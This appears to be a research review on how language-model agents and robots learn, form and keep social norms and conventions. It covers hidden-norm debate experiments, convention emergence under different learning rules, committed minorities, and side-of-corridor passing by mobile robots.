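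Training raised the model's accuracy on the exercises from 53.4% to 83.6% for judging other agents' moves and from 26.0% to 56.9% for choosing actions. But in the full test, it still barely changed its beliefs after watching others. That test required it to keep a hypothesis up to date over 200 steps while pursuing its own goals, whereas each exercise consisted of one question about a supplied history of events. Larger models might gain more from the same training.

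### What a poor learner costs the others

The weaker language models collided with other agents more often. The other agents also took longer routes and earned less reward when they shared the café with a weak model. These measures cover delays, missed goals and collisions, but not offence, because only the agent that breaks a norm loses the 20 points. In a care home, a robot that keeps breaking residents' rules would also annoy them, so the harm to them could be greater than the grid-world results suggest.

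### A community that responds with silence

A red X is an unusually clear sanction. Wynn and colleagues tested a vaguer one in text debates. A small newcomer model, Gemma-3 4B, answered 50 difficult multiple-choice questions alongside two GPT-5 Nano agents that knew a hidden norm. If the newcomer's message followed the norm, the two agents shared their reasoning, which helped the newcomer answer correctly. Otherwise they replied only "No response."

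The 48 norms concerned the form of a message. Some required a star emoji, exactly three paragraphs or the opening "Great question!", and others required made-up words, such as "plok" instead of "therefore". The newcomer only watched at first, then joined in more and more often.

When the newcomer had only a memory of its last ten debates, it rarely followed the norm, and its accuracy stayed below 30%. Replacing it with a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet, hardly helped. The newcomer's memory contained the examples it needed, but its instructions didn't mention a norm. It was instructed to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if the others didn't want to engage, and it could have done that by politely asking them to continue, which would not have met the norm.

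The researchers then added a "normative module", a second model that edits the newcomer's message before the others see it. They compared four versions.

| Module | How it works |
|---|---|
| Direct Edit | Rewrites the message to match past conversations, without stating a rule |
| Infer + Edit | Describes the norm in one or two sentences, then edits the message to fit |
| Contrastive | Compares messages that follow the norm with ones that received no useful reply, then states a rule and edits |
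| Theory of Mind | Estimates what each of the other agents believes the norm to be, then combines this with its own guess and edits |

The modules helped a good deal, but unevenly. With Direct Edit, messages followed the norm 61% of the time on average. With Infer + Edit, the rate was 63% on Gemma 4 31B, but only 12% on GPT-5 Nano and 6% on Qwen3 8B. Any error in Infer + Edit's description of the norm carries over into every edit. In one case, the norm was to include the phrase "As an AI language model", and the description mentioned the phrase but mostly called for clear and well-structured reasoning.

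Some failures probably had little to do with finding the norm. When a norm required using a word an exact number of times, messages complied only 17% of the time, compared with 42% when it set a minimum. Language models often miscount words, so a module could find the norm and still break it. Other results are harder to explain. Direct Edit on Qwen3 8B opened messages with the required made-up word 62% of the time when that word was "gramblix", but only 1.6% of the time when it was "zorbax".

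Part of the improvement came from telling a model what to look for. The modules' prompts directed the model to look for a hidden rule or at least to match the group's style, and the Theory of Mind prompt even specified that the norm concerned symbols, wording and formatting. A care robot's designers could likewise tell it to expect unwritten rules, but they couldn't tell it whether the next one would be about armchairs, noise or time of day.

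### Copying habits along with the norm

Wynn and colleagues next gave individual agents habits that nobody enforced. In their illustration, the norm is to include a smiley face, but one agent also writes in lower case and another uses many exclamation marks. A newcomer that copies either habit is over-imitating.

The modules that followed the norm best also over-imitated most, and many copied the habits more often than they followed the norm. In one run, the norm required a lightning bolt. The Theory of Mind module's rule correctly included the bolt, but also required a star, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish". The two modules designed to take sanctions into account over-imitated somewhat less.

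A newcomer could have told the habits apart from the norm by watching other agents. If one leaves out the star and the others still talk to it, the star isn't required. The newcomer could also have experimented. If it has found four features, one of which is the norm, it can send messages that each leave out a different feature and see whether the others respond. Three messages are enough, because if all three get a response, the norm must be the feature it never left out. But none of the modules planned such experiments, and a newcomer that copies all four features already gets responses, so it has little reason to experiment.

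Copying everything is a reasonable strategy when it has no downside, so the researchers added one. They limited replies to 200 words and gave the other agents long-winded habits that would use up much of that limit, such as opening with a sonnet or listing at least twelve numbered steps. Both the newcomer and its module knew about the limit. In experiments with preschoolers, children copied fewer pointless actions when copying had a downside. In this test, the AI agents followed the norm less often and also answered fewer questions correctly. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest of the module models, both measures fell by more than half.

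Wynn and colleagues conclude that the agents kept copying and had too little room left for the norm or the answer. That would explain the drop, but the sonnets and lists may also have made the norm harder to find in the transcripts.

NormGym's results on over-imitation look better. Li and colleagues took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 100% and gave all the other agents an extra, unsanctioned habit, either using the same exit or pausing after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol still scored 100% on six of the norms and never mistook the habit for the norm. It did worse on the other two, which prohibited using a particular door. In one case, it took the pauses as a sign of rules about queueing and right of way, and missed the rule about the door.

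The two results conflict less than they seem to. GPT-5.6 Sol is a much stronger model than those in the debates. Its feedback was also clearer, since a red X identifies the offending move, while silence could be a reaction to any part of a message. The NormGym test was also easier to pass. It used only norms that the model had already mastered, and its score didn't count copying, so a newcomer that paused after every move could still reach both goals without a violation. When the others all used the same exit, the newcomer had little reason to copy them because its instructions named the door it should use.

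The invented rules in Opus 5's final beliefs suggest that strong models also have trouble telling norms apart from other things they notice. Wynn and colleagues propose building systems that work out whether a message would still have been sanctioned without a particular feature. An agent in a debate can test this by leaving the feature out, at the risk of one unanswered message. Similarly, if one resident of a care home always hums in the snack queue, a robot could learn whether it has to hum too by queuing silently. But if it tested whether it had to queue by going straight to the trolley, it would upset everyone waiting.

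## How a convention forms among learners and what keeps it stable

A newcomer to a café or a care home can learn a convention from the people who already follow it. When everyone is a newcomer, there is no convention to copy, and the first choices are more or less random. The group can still settle on a single convention, because each learner reacts to the behavior it happened to meet early on.

### From early accidents to a shared habit

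*On the emergence of social conventions* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1997) gives the example of factory robots that have to start using one of two attachment widgets. Either widget works, but two robots that choose different ones can't join their parts without a costly conversion. The widgets came out two years after the robots, so the designer could not have told the robots which to use and could only have given them a general rule for choosing between options.

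In one model of how conventions form, two randomly chosen agents meet in each round, and each chooses one of two actions. Both gain 1 if their actions match and lose 1 if they don't. Under the proposed rule, called highest cumulative reward, each agent tracks the total reward it has received from each action and switches when the other action has the higher total.

Two agents on their own can get stuck under this rule. If one starts on the left and the other on the right, both lose 1. The action each hasn't tried has a total of 0, which is higher than −1, so both switch and fail to match again. Their totals keep changing in the same way, and they never match. In a larger group, meetings with other partners break the deadlock.

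Two learners can settle on a convention by chance. *Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates* (Boutilier, 2013) describes two agents that choose at random whenever both actions look equally good. If their first choices match, each takes this as evidence that the other will do the same again, and they keep that action forever. If their choices differ, both switch, so their choices differ again and both actions look equally good once more. They therefore choose at random again every second round until they match, and the probability that they have settled is 50% after the first round, 75% after the third and 87.5% after the fifth.

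In a population, the same process turns a small majority into a large one. Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that with two actions, their rule is equivalent to each agent adopting the action it has seen more often in others. Suppose 52% of a large population keeps left, and every agent follows the majority of its last 11 partners. Most agents will have met a nearly even mix, but about 55% will have met more left-keepers than right-keepers. If everyone now updates at once, 55% keep left. Repeating the step raises the share to 64%, then 84%, then over 99%. If 52% had kept right at the start, nearly everyone would have ended up keeping right.

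Shoham and Tennenholtz also prove that the probability of reaching a convention approaches 1 as the number of rounds grows, and that the agents never leave a convention once they reach it. They stay because they don't explore. Once everyone keeps left, keeping left earns 1 in every meeting, and nobody tries the right.

Their simulations used 100 agents with random starting choices. After 800 rounds, in which each agent had 16 meetings on average, more than 85% of the agents agreed in 3,010 of 4,000 trials. When agents erased their memory each time they switched choices, that number rose to 3,298 trials. Forgetting helps because old experience dates from a time when the others behaved differently. Memory worked best when it covered the last 200 to 300 rounds, or about four to six meetings per agent.

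Agents also did worse when they updated less often. *Predicting the Expected Behavior of Agents that Learn About Agents* (Vidal and Durfee, 2018) fitted a curve to results from a stricter test, which required 95% agreement after 1,600 rounds. On that curve, about 3,800 of 4,000 trials succeed when agents update after every round, and about 3,000 when they wait 200 rounds. A fleet of robots that learns only from a nightly update would have this kind of delay.

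Having more options slowed the agents, but the number of successful trials halved only when the number of options grew more than fourfold.

### Learning from changing partners

The highest-cumulative-reward rule is very simple, and robots generally use more elaborate learning methods. In *Emergence of Norms Through Social Learning*, Sen and Airiau asked whether a population of agents using such methods would also converge. In what they call social learning, an agent learns one policy from meetings with many partners instead of adapting to a single partner it meets repeatedly. Their "norms" are conventions in this report's terminology, because the agents don't sanction each other.

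Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau (2008), in *Norm Emergence Under Constrained Interactions in Diverse Societies*, placed 225 agents on a 15-by-15 grid. Each agent chose which side of the road to drive on, earning 4 if its choice matched that of the agent it met and −1 if it didn't. The agents couldn't recognise one another and saw only their own meetings. How long they took to settle on a common side depended heavily on how they learned.

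| Learning method | How it works | Rounds until a convention |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Estimates the value of each action | About 100 |
| WoLF-PHC | Adjusts the probability of each action, faster when doing badly | About 1,000 |
| Fictitious play | Picks the best reply to the record of partners' past actions | About 50,000 |

The researchers counted a convention as established when the average payoff reached 3.5. With an exploration rate of 0.1, two agents who agree on a side match only 90.5% of the time, which gives an average payoff of 3.525. The threshold was therefore close to the highest average the Q-learning agents could reach, and a population with a sizeable group of dissenters would have fallen short of it.

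In *Norm emergence in spatially constrained interactions*, Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau found that conventions formed fastest when agents met only their four nearest neighbours. This surprised them, because small neighbourhoods might have produced patches with different conventions that blocked one another, but frequent meetings with the same few neighbours mattered more. Patches can still last if groups are separate enough. The paper mentions an earlier experiment in which two populations that seldom interacted developed different conventions. Robots that spend most of their time in service corridors, where they mainly meet other robots, could likewise develop different conventions from the residents.

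### Reflexes under the learning

Agents in these models choose left or right in an instant and can't change that choice, whereas two robots approaching each other can watch what the other does and swerve. Freire and colleagues tested what this ability to react adds, using a game called the Battle of the Exes. Two people who have just broken up take their coffee break at the same time and want to avoid each other. One café has great coffee and the other has average coffee. If both go to the same café, each scores 0. If they go to different cafés, the one with average coffee scores 1, and the one with great coffee scores 4 in one version of the game and 2 in another.

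As with the dropped phone call, the two have to do different things, and both prefer the same role. They can form a convention in which one of them always gets the great coffee, or they can take turns.

The players were two simulated two-wheeled robots, each with left and right sensors for each reward and for the other robot. Their reflexes came from simple wiring between sensors and wheels. When a reward was closer to the right-hand sensor, the left wheel sped up and the robot turned towards the reward. The wiring from the sensors for the other robot was reversed, so each robot turned away from the other.

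A learning layer above the reflexes chose one of three actions at the start of each round: go for the high reward, go for the low reward, or leave the round to the reflexes. It based this choice on whether the robot had received the high reward, the low reward or nothing in the previous round. If it chose the high reward, it switched off the attraction to the low one, and vice versa. The reflex for avoiding the other robot stayed on.

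Freire and colleagues compared these robots with pairs of people from an experiment by Hawkins and Goldstone. Players could change course during a round in the "dynamic" condition but not in the "ballistic" condition, so the simulated robots used only their learning layer in the latter. Efficiency is the share of the available reward that a pair collected. Fairness is 1 when both players get the high reward equally often. The third measure is how surprising each outcome was given the earlier ones, so a lower score means a more stable pattern. The table shows the averages for the version with a high reward of 4.

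| | Efficiency | Fairness | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, dynamic | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Robots, dynamic | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.09 |
| People, ballistic | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Robots, ballistic | 0.46 | 0.50 | 1.16 |

With reflexes, the robots collected about as much as people did and shared it about as fairly, but they were much less predictable. If the scores are in bits, a surprise of 0.56 corresponds to a probability of about 68% for the outcome that occurred, and 1.09 to about 47%. Some pairs of robots settled into taking turns or into a pattern where one robot always won. But the high efficiency came largely from last-second swerving, which avoids a tie without creating any expectation about the next round.

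In the ballistic condition, the learning layer alone had an efficiency of 0.46, slightly worse than tossing coins. Two players who toss coins score 0.5 because they avoid each other half the time. Reflexes alone led to more ties and less stable patterns than the two layers together. Freire and colleagues point out that their learner barely represents the other player. The robot has to learn separately what to do after a win and after a loss, whereas people can grasp turn-taking as a single idea.

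Hawkins and Goldstone found that people who could change course relied more on stable conventions when more was at stake, and improvised when less was. Similarly, drivers keep to one side of the road, while pedestrians on a busy pavement dodge one another. The simulated robots also relied on their reflexes in fewer rounds as the high reward rose from 1 to 32. Part of that trend may come from the learning rule, because larger rewards push the robot's choice probabilities further from their equal starting values.

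The Lingodroids, a pair of physical mobile robots, formed a convention while they explored. Each robot built its own map from its own travels, so the two maps differed, but the robots still developed a shared set of names for places. They then combined these names with words for distance and direction to describe unvisited areas behind closed doors. When the doors opened, the robots could use the descriptions to find their way there.

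Place names are a convenient case because any sound can serve as a name and using a wrong name upsets nobody. The Lingodroids also had no existing vocabulary to match.

### How much exploration a convention survives

Learners that keep exploring can undermine their own convention. Take two learners that gain 1 for matching and 0 otherwise, and let both use softmax choice with a temperature of T. If each keeps left with probability *p*, going left earns *p* on average and going right earns 1 − *p*. The difference is 2*p* − 1, and the softmax formula becomes

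p = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(2p − 1)/T))

If a value of *p* solves this equation, two learners that have experienced it will keep producing it. The equation is a special case of one in *Coevolutionary networks of reinforcement-learning agents* (Kianercy and Galstyan, 2013). The equation assumes that the learners meet many times between updates, so that chance variation averages out.

One solution is always *p* = 0.5, where both learners choose at random and no convention exists. If one learner leans slightly to the left, choosing it with probability 0.5 + *d*, the other learner's probability of choosing left moves to about 0.5 + *d*/(2T), where T is the temperature. The lean grows into a convention if the temperature is below 0.5 and dies out if it is above 0.5. For example, each response doubles the lean at a temperature of 0.25 and halves it at a temperature of 1.

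The table shows the solutions. The last column is for a single softmax learner among people who always keep left.

| Temperature | Each of two learners keeps the convention | The two learners match | One learner among settled people keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 0.3 | 95% | 91% | 97% |
| 0.4 | 86% | 75% | 92% |
| 0.45 | 76% | 64% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 88% |

As the temperature rises from 0.4 to 0.5, the two learners lose their convention completely, while the behavior of the robot among settled people barely changes. When both are learning, every stray move by one gives the other less reason to keep left, so the other strays more too. Settled people don't stray more when the robot does, so the robot still gets a clear signal that left is better.

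These temperatures apply to a payoff of 1. In Choosing Sides, where a match is worth 10, the threshold is a temperature of 5. A convention with a higher payoff can therefore withstand more exploration. *Emergence and Stability of Social Conventions in Conflict Situations* likewise found that the stability of learned conventions depends on the agents' payoffs.

With two actions to choose from, an epsilon-greedy robot strays from the convention with probability ε/2, so at an ε of 0.1 it matches people who already follow the convention 95% of the time. When two such learners have a convention of keeping left, raising ε makes them stray more often. But at any ε below 1, each still keeps left in more than half of the meetings, so left remains the better choice for the other and the convention does not collapse.

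That argument also relies on averages. A learner with a short memory can mistake a few stray moves for a change of convention. If it judged by its last three partners, and each had a 5% chance of straying, at least two of the three would stray about once in 140 times.

Failed movements have the same effect as exploration. In one of Boutilier's examples, an agent that tries to go left ends up on the right 10% of the time. Two agents that both intend to go left then end up together in only 82% of their meetings, and a run of failures can make them abandon a convention they had already reached. Boutilier's remedy is to let agents use evidence they can all see to rule out the alternatives, and then stop reconsidering. A care robot could do something similar by exploring less once it knows which side the residents keep to, but it would then take longer to notice if they changed sides.

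### Sanctions and silly rules

Norms against littering are harder to sustain than a rule of the road, because people are tempted to break them. Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that their rule eventually leads everyone to cooperate in a game of this kind too. In simulation, however, this took so long that they consider the rule useless for most practical purposes.

Sanctions can make complying with a norm the better choice. Suppose that a person loses 1 point of reward by carrying litter to the bin and 5 points by being rebuked. If others rebuke 10% of litterers, littering loses 0.5 points on average and is still the better choice. If they rebuke 30%, it loses 1.5 points and complying is better. The norm therefore depends on how many people enforce it, and each may be tempted to leave that to others.

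A learner can litter repeatedly to find out how often it is rebuked, but watching what happens to others is quicker. Researchers have built software agents that learn from public sanctions in this way. Each agent is a reinforcement learner with two extra parts: a classifier that learns from the group's sanctions to label behaviour as approved or disapproved, and a motivation to punish what the group punishes. Social norms emerged in groups of these agents, and the researchers examined when this helped the group.

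This design resembles the way a convention spreads. Each agent's punishments become examples for the others, so a few early punishments can determine what the whole group later condemns. That process doesn't guarantee a useful rule. The agents knew which behaviour the group was punishing, whereas a robot in a lounge may not even notice a resident's frown.

Köster and colleagues studied how agents learn to follow and enforce norms in a world with taboo berries. One kind of berry was poisonous, but its effects were delayed, so the agents had trouble connecting the harm with the berry. When eating it was taboo, the agents avoided it better because others punished them soon after they ate it.

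The researchers then made it taboo to eat a harmless berry as well. This silly rule put good food off limits for no apparent benefit. Yet with it, the agents learned to punish violations and comply with the taboos faster and more reliably. The second taboo gave them more practice at punishing violations, and that skill carried over to the important rule. The group also did better overall, though in the 2020 version of the study this advantage appeared in the middle stages of learning.

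The experiment rewarded agents for punishing violators, so they never had to decide whether enforcement was worth the trouble. It shows that silly rules can help agents learn to enforce norms when they already have a reason to, but it doesn't explain where that reason comes from. This limits how far the result applies to human groups.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that silly rules also help people tell whether a group still enforces its rules. In their model, silly rules made a system of norms more robust and adaptable when something shook people's confidence in it. As an invented example, suppose a group that enforces its rules sanctions 80% of violations, and one that has stopped caring sanctions 20%. Each sanction someone sees then multiplies their odds that the group still enforces its rules by 4. Someone who starts out 50% sure needs to see three sanctions in a row to become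 98% sure. That takes three months if people break only an important rule, once a month, but about three weeks if they also break a dress code once a week.

People can also quickly tell from the same observations when enforcement has collapsed, and stop relying on it. But this is worthwhile only if a silly rule takes little time or effort, and the Awá spend four hours a day making arrows, which suggests that real silly rules can take a lot.

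A rule may therefore be useful even if a robot can see no purpose in it. If the residents always push in their chairs after dinner and complain when someone forgets, a robot that leaves chairs out harms nobody directly, but it might make the residents less sure that the home's other rules hold.

### Committed minorities

A convention can also fall because some group members refuse to follow it. In the earlier of the two grid studies by Mukherjee and colleagues, a few of the 225 agents always drove on the right and never learned. One such agent did not change how fast a convention formed, but two or more made it form faster. When one fixed agent kept left and another kept right, the whole population still settled on one side in the runs they show, although the researchers had expected each fixed agent's neighbours to match it.

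Those populations had no convention when the fixed agents started. *Hierarchical Heuristic Learning towards Efficient Norm Emergence* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier study in which researchers added a small number of fixed agents after a convention had formed. The whole population eventually switched to the fixed agents' convention, even though replacing an established convention would seem much harder than starting one.

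*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) repeated the test with groups of language models. After the models had agreed on one of two names, a committed minority used only the other. Once the minority reached a critical size, the whole population adopted its name. Below that size, the rest kept using the original name.

The critical size was 2% for Llama-3-70B-Instruct but 67%, a majority, for Llama-2-70b-Chat. These models preferred some names to others from the start, and a group needed more committed agents to overturn a preferred name than to introduce one. Populations of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct preferred one name so strongly that they abandoned the weaker one without any committed agents. The percentages therefore reflect the models' bias as well as the influence of the committed agents.

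In an experiment with people that Damon Centola and colleagues published in 2018, a committed minority had to make up about 25% of the group to overturn an established convention. The participants had to agree on names and had no particular attachment to the ones they used. People might resist change longer if they cared about a convention or punished those who broke it.

The softmax equation helps explain why a minority can be enough to overturn a convention. Suppose a share *c* of a large population always goes right, while the rest learn and meet partners at random from the whole population. If each learner goes left with probability *q*, a learner's next partner goes left with probability (1 − *c*)*q*, which replaces *p* on the right-hand side of the equation. Above a certain value of *c*, the equation has no solution in which most learners go left. The table gives that value for a payoff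 of 1.

| Temperature of the learners | Committed share that overturns the convention |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 32% |
| 0.2 | 21% |
| 0.3 | 12% |
| 0.4 | 4% |

Learners that keep left and never explore switch to the right only when half of their partners keep right. Learners that explore a lot already coordinate less reliably, so a small group committed to keeping right can make them switch. Exploration therefore weakens a convention in a way that may go unnoticed. At a temperature of 0.3, learners in a group without committed members still keep left 95% of the time, but they switch if one member in eight is committed to keeping right.

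### Many identical robots among people

A manufacturer may install the same policy in every robot it sells, so ten of its robots would all keep to the same side. If that is the wrong side and the robots no longer learn, they act like a committed minority. If the ten robots each picked a side at random instead, they would split about evenly between left and right, and their influence would roughly cancel out.

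In the models above, the influence of committed agents depends on how often others meet them, not on how many there are. Suppose a home has 45 residents and five robots, so robots are 10% of the total. If each robot spends six times as long in the corridors as a resident does, about 40% of a resident's encounters there would be with robots, which is above the threshold in the experiments with people.

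The residents would not necessarily change sides. Agents in the models treat all partners alike, but people can tell a robot from a neighbour, so they might step to the right for robots and keep left with one another. They can also complain to the manager, who can have all five robots reprogrammed the same afternoon. None of these experiments mixed robots with people, so their thresholds can't predict how many robots it would take to shift a home's conventions.

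Robots that are still learning are not committed, so in principle they should yield to the residents, but whether they do depends on whom they meet. Suppose the robots have agreed to keep right, every resident keeps left, and 60% of a robot's encounters are with other robots. If each match gives a reward of 10, keeping right earns 6 on average and keeping left earns 4, so no robot gains by switching alone. The designers could solve this by having the robots learn which side to take only from their encounters with people.

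## Matching human conventions when people and robots pass each other

Pedestrians in the United States, Spain and Germany prefer the right side of a walkway, and those in Singapore, Japan and India prefer the left. Marpally, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ACME*, give this as one reason for recording how people and robots move around each other in several countries. A robot that always takes the same side of a hallway will follow the local preference in some of these countries and get in people's way in others.

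### The side that simulated robots settled on

In *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Everett and colleagues (2017) examined whether passing rules can arise from efficiency alone. They began with an earlier system called CADRL, in which simulated robots are trained by reinforcement learning to reach their goals quickly without colliding. The reward did not depend on which side the robots passed each other. Each robot observed the other's position, velocity and size but not its goal. The robots exchanged no messages, and each assumed that the other was using the same policy.

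When two similar robots had to swap places, each kept to its own right. They did the same if one started slightly off-centre. With a larger offset, they passed on the left because that route was shorter.

Two robots of different sizes and speeds, however, passed on the left. People's convention depends on where the other person is, but the robots' network combined position with velocity, size and goal, and any of these could change which side a robot chose. The preference also depended largely on the network's initial values and on the random scenes in which the robots practised. Residents who met several such robots in a corridor would have no simple rule for predicting which way each one would go.

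A newer version, trained with up to four robots at a time, developed a stronger preference, but it matched no human system. The robots mostly passed on the right and also overtook on the right, whereas people who keep right overtake on the left.

### Penalty zones

Chen and colleagues then added a small bias to the reward. They reasoned that violations are easy to specify, even though it is hard to specify exactly how people move. In the right-handed version, a robot lost reward when an oncoming robot was 1 to 4 metres ahead and up to 2 metres to its right. It also lost reward when a slower robot heading the same way was just ahead on its left, because the faster robot would then be overtaking on the wrong side. A third zone covered crossing paths. Mirroring the zones produced the left-handed version.

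The table shows how often simulated pairs followed the right-handed rules in 200 random scenes. In the remaining cases they followed the left-handed ones. ORCA is a fixed geometric rule for avoiding collisions.

| | Passing | Crossing | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| CADRL | 63% | 62% | 57% |
| Newer system, no zones | 90% | 68% | 37% |
| Newer system, left-handed zones | 2% | 15% | 14% |
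| Newer system, right-handed zones | 98% | 85% | 83% |

The robots still broke the rules when a detour would have taken too long, and the designers can change how readily they do so by adjusting the size of the penalty. Following the right-handed rules raised the average delay from 0.27 to 0.31 seconds per trip. With four robots in the scene, compliance fell to 88% for passing and about 70% for crossing and overtaking.

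The zones didn't have to be precise. Training converged within 700 episodes, and the robots then chose the intended side in every validation scene. With zones 30% smaller, training took 1,250 episodes but produced much the same behaviour, because a robot that passes correctly never enters a zone of either size. Larger zones could make training unstable.

Random exploration was a poor way for robots to learn to pass on the other side. A robot that has learned to pass on the left has to make a series of unusual moves to pass on the right, and an epsilon-greedy robot usually corrects a single stray step with the next one. In a hypothetical case where the change took ten random steps in a row, each with a 5% chance, it would happen about once in 10 trillion attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore mirrored some of the recorded paths, so that the robots also learned from passes on the side they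 hadn't tried. Without mirroring, some policies still used the wrong side after 2,000 episodes. Mirroring works because the two sides are physically equivalent, and it would also spare people from meeting a robot that was trying out the wrong side.

Finally, the researchers put the right-handed policy on a wheeled vehicle and sent the vehicle to ten random destinations, on average more than 50 metres apart, in a busy indoor area. The people it met were tourists and students between lectures, not recruited participants. About ten people a minute came within 2 metres of it. At its normal speed of 1.2 metres per second, the full route would have taken at least seven minutes, with about 70 close encounters. A safety driver walked behind and never had to intervene.

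The researchers report that the vehicle generally respected the norms, but they don't say how often it passed people on each side or compare it with a policy trained without zones. The vehicle also learned nothing from the people it met. Its designers knew that North Americans keep right and chose the zones to match, so the trial shows that a robot can apply a known convention among pedestrians but doesn't show that it can discover one.

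### Good partners in training, bad partners elsewhere

The robots in these simulations practised with copies of themselves, a method called self-play. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2019) tested what happens when an agent trained this way joins a group that has settled on a different convention.

In their traffic game, ten software agents moved around a grid, and each could see only nearby agents. An agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and then received a new goal. It lost 5 for hitting another agent and 0.1 for hitting a wall. The researchers trained 20 separate groups for 800,000 episodes each. They had to raise the penalty for collisions gradually over the first half of training, because otherwise the agents could get stuck never moving, much like the overcautious networks in NormGym.

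Some groups of agents learned to drive on the left and others on the right. Agents scored well with the partners they had trained with, but an agent from a left-driving group scored lower when placed among nine right-drivers. Its high training score did not reveal this problem. If the two conventions are equally likely to emerge, self-play will produce the wrong one half the time, and more training with the same partners won't help.

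Lerer and Peysakhovich's remedy was to show the agent a few examples of what the real group does. Each example paired a situation with the action that a member of the group took in it. During self-play, the agent then maximised

expected reward + λ × Σ log P(observed action)

where P is the probability that its own policy gives to the action in each example, and λ sets how much the examples count. If the policy gives an observed action a probability of 50%, that example contributes −0.69. Raising the probability to 95% improves this to −0.05.

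Twenty examples, two for each of the ten agents, were enough for training to reach the group's convention. An agent that only imitated the 20 examples drove badly, because the examples cover very few of the situations it will meet. Self-play can teach an agent to reach goals and avoid crashes on either side of the road, so the examples only have to show which side the group uses. In *Performance-Preserving Online Adaptation in Social Navigation via Diffusion Steering* (2026), a simulated robot instead adapts to a keep-left or keep-right rule after its initial training.

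The examples become more important as the number of possible conventions grows. In a second game, one agent had to tell another which of three landmarks to go to, using any of 20 symbols. That allows 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 codes, and agents from separately trained pairs could not understand each other. In a third game, two agents could each collect plants for 1 point or catch a stag together for 5 points each. Ordinary self-play never led to hunting, because going after the stag alone earns nothing. With a moderate number of examples from a partner that hunted, the agent often learned to hunt too. A robot could therefore use examples to learn a human convention that it would almost never reach by exploring with copies of itself.

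Forcing agents to copy the examples can also lead a group to settle on behavior that matches no convention. Suppose five agents choose between A and B, and each earns 1 point for every other agent that makes the same choice. Normally all five end up choosing A or all five end up choosing B. If the designers force one agent always to choose A, the other four can still settle on B. Gradually reducing λ to zero avoids this problem, although a constant value did not cause it in the three games.

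All the partners in these experiments were software agents. The method also assumes that nobody in the simulated game gains by breaking the group's convention. This is true of keeping left, but not of waiting for anyone with a walking frame if the simulation rewards only speed. In that case, self-play will discourage the waiting that the examples show. For a norm like that, the simulation would have to include the sanctions that keep it in place.

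### A wheelchair that counted where people walk

Johnson and Kuipers (2018), in *Socially-Aware Navigation Using Topological Maps and Social Norm Learning*, had a robot learn which side of a corridor to keep to by observing pedestrians. Their robotic wheelchair, Vulcan, drove around buildings at the University of Michigan and recorded where people walked in the corridors. It measured each person's position on a scale from 0 at the wall on their left to 1 at the wall on their right. It then divided the scale into equal bins and used the share of people in each bin to estimate how likely a person is to walk there.

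Vulcan kept separate counts of where people walked in different situations, such as when someone was approaching on one side or when crossing from one area into another. It didn't record which corridor the people were in, so it could apply what it had learned to buildings it had never visited. Its route planner then penalized positions where few people walked. The robot learned the convention without trial and error, so nobody had to put up with its mistakes.

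The researchers compared the new planner with the old one, which had no preference for either side, by running the robot for about 90 minutes with each. The passers-by didn't know about the experiment, and a researcher was ready to take over if anything became unsafe.

| | Old planner | With the learned norm |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's average position in corridors | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Pedestrians' average position in corridors | 0.55 | 0.62 |
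| Encounters with oncoming people | 42 | 61 |
| Share of these passed on the robot's left | 59.5% | 88.5% |
| Average passing distance | 0.50 m | 0.52 m |

When everyone keeps right, oncoming people pass on the robot's left, so the robot had learned the American convention. The figures on passing are the best evidence for this. The comparisons of average position are far less certain than they look, because the robot recorded positions many times a second and consecutive readings from the same walk are nearly identical.

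Pedestrians also walked 15 to 20 centimetres further to the right when the robot followed the norm. Johnson and Kuipers suggest that people followed the norm more closely because the robot's behaviour was easier to predict. A simpler explanation for at least part of the shift is that a wheelchair keeping to its own right is on the oncoming person's left, and people move away from it. The pedestrians' positions hardly changed at doorways and other transitions.

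A robot that keeps counting which side people pass on while it drives will partly be measuring its own influence. If it starts on the wrong side and makes people move over, its counts may make the wrong side look normal. Vulcan avoided most of this problem because it collected its data with the old planner, which stayed near the middle.

### Signalling a side and deciding who goes first

Even people who share a convention sometimes step the same way, step back together and block each other again. Siebinga and Abbink (2025), in *Can a mobile robot learn from a pedestrian model*, call this the "sidewalk salsa". They trained a simulated robot with a model of a pedestrian who estimates the risk of a collision from the robot's position and heading, and changes course when the risk gets too high.

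The robot learned to pick a side early. A second version also lost reward when the modelled pedestrian perceived a risk. It learned to turn visibly away once it was close enough for the pedestrian to respond to its heading. In 200 encounters, almost none of the pedestrians perceived enough risk to change course, whereas almost all did with a standard robot that reacted only when it got close.

A clear signal can prevent the dance whichever side the robot chooses, so it may help a robot that doesn't know the local convention. But people would still have to go against their habits if the robot signalled the wrong side. Siebinga and Abbink caution that nobody has validated their pedestrian model on real people, and that the robot swerved before it got near the pedestrian and sped up towards the end of the pavement.

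When two parties' paths cross, they have to decide who goes first. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, studied this with a two-player computer game. One player controlled a pedestrian and the other a vehicle, and both could change only their speed. Each started with 50 points and lost some by accelerating or braking. Whoever crossed first gained 50 points. After a collision, the pedestrian's score was −150 and the vehicle's was −100.

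The researchers collected 3,456 games between 96 people and compared those that went well with those that went badly. They found three features of good coordination.

- Outcome predictability: it becomes clear early who will go first. The researchers measured this by the entropy of a prediction over three outcomes. Entropy is 1.58 bits when all three are equally likely and about 0.34 bits when one has a 95% chance and the others 2.5% each.
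- Value alignment: one player claims priority and the other gives way. Each player gets an angle from 0° (selfish) to 90° (altruistic), and the two should add up to about 90°.
- Advantage awareness: the player who is closer or faster goes first, and the vehicle is somewhat bolder because a collision costs it less.

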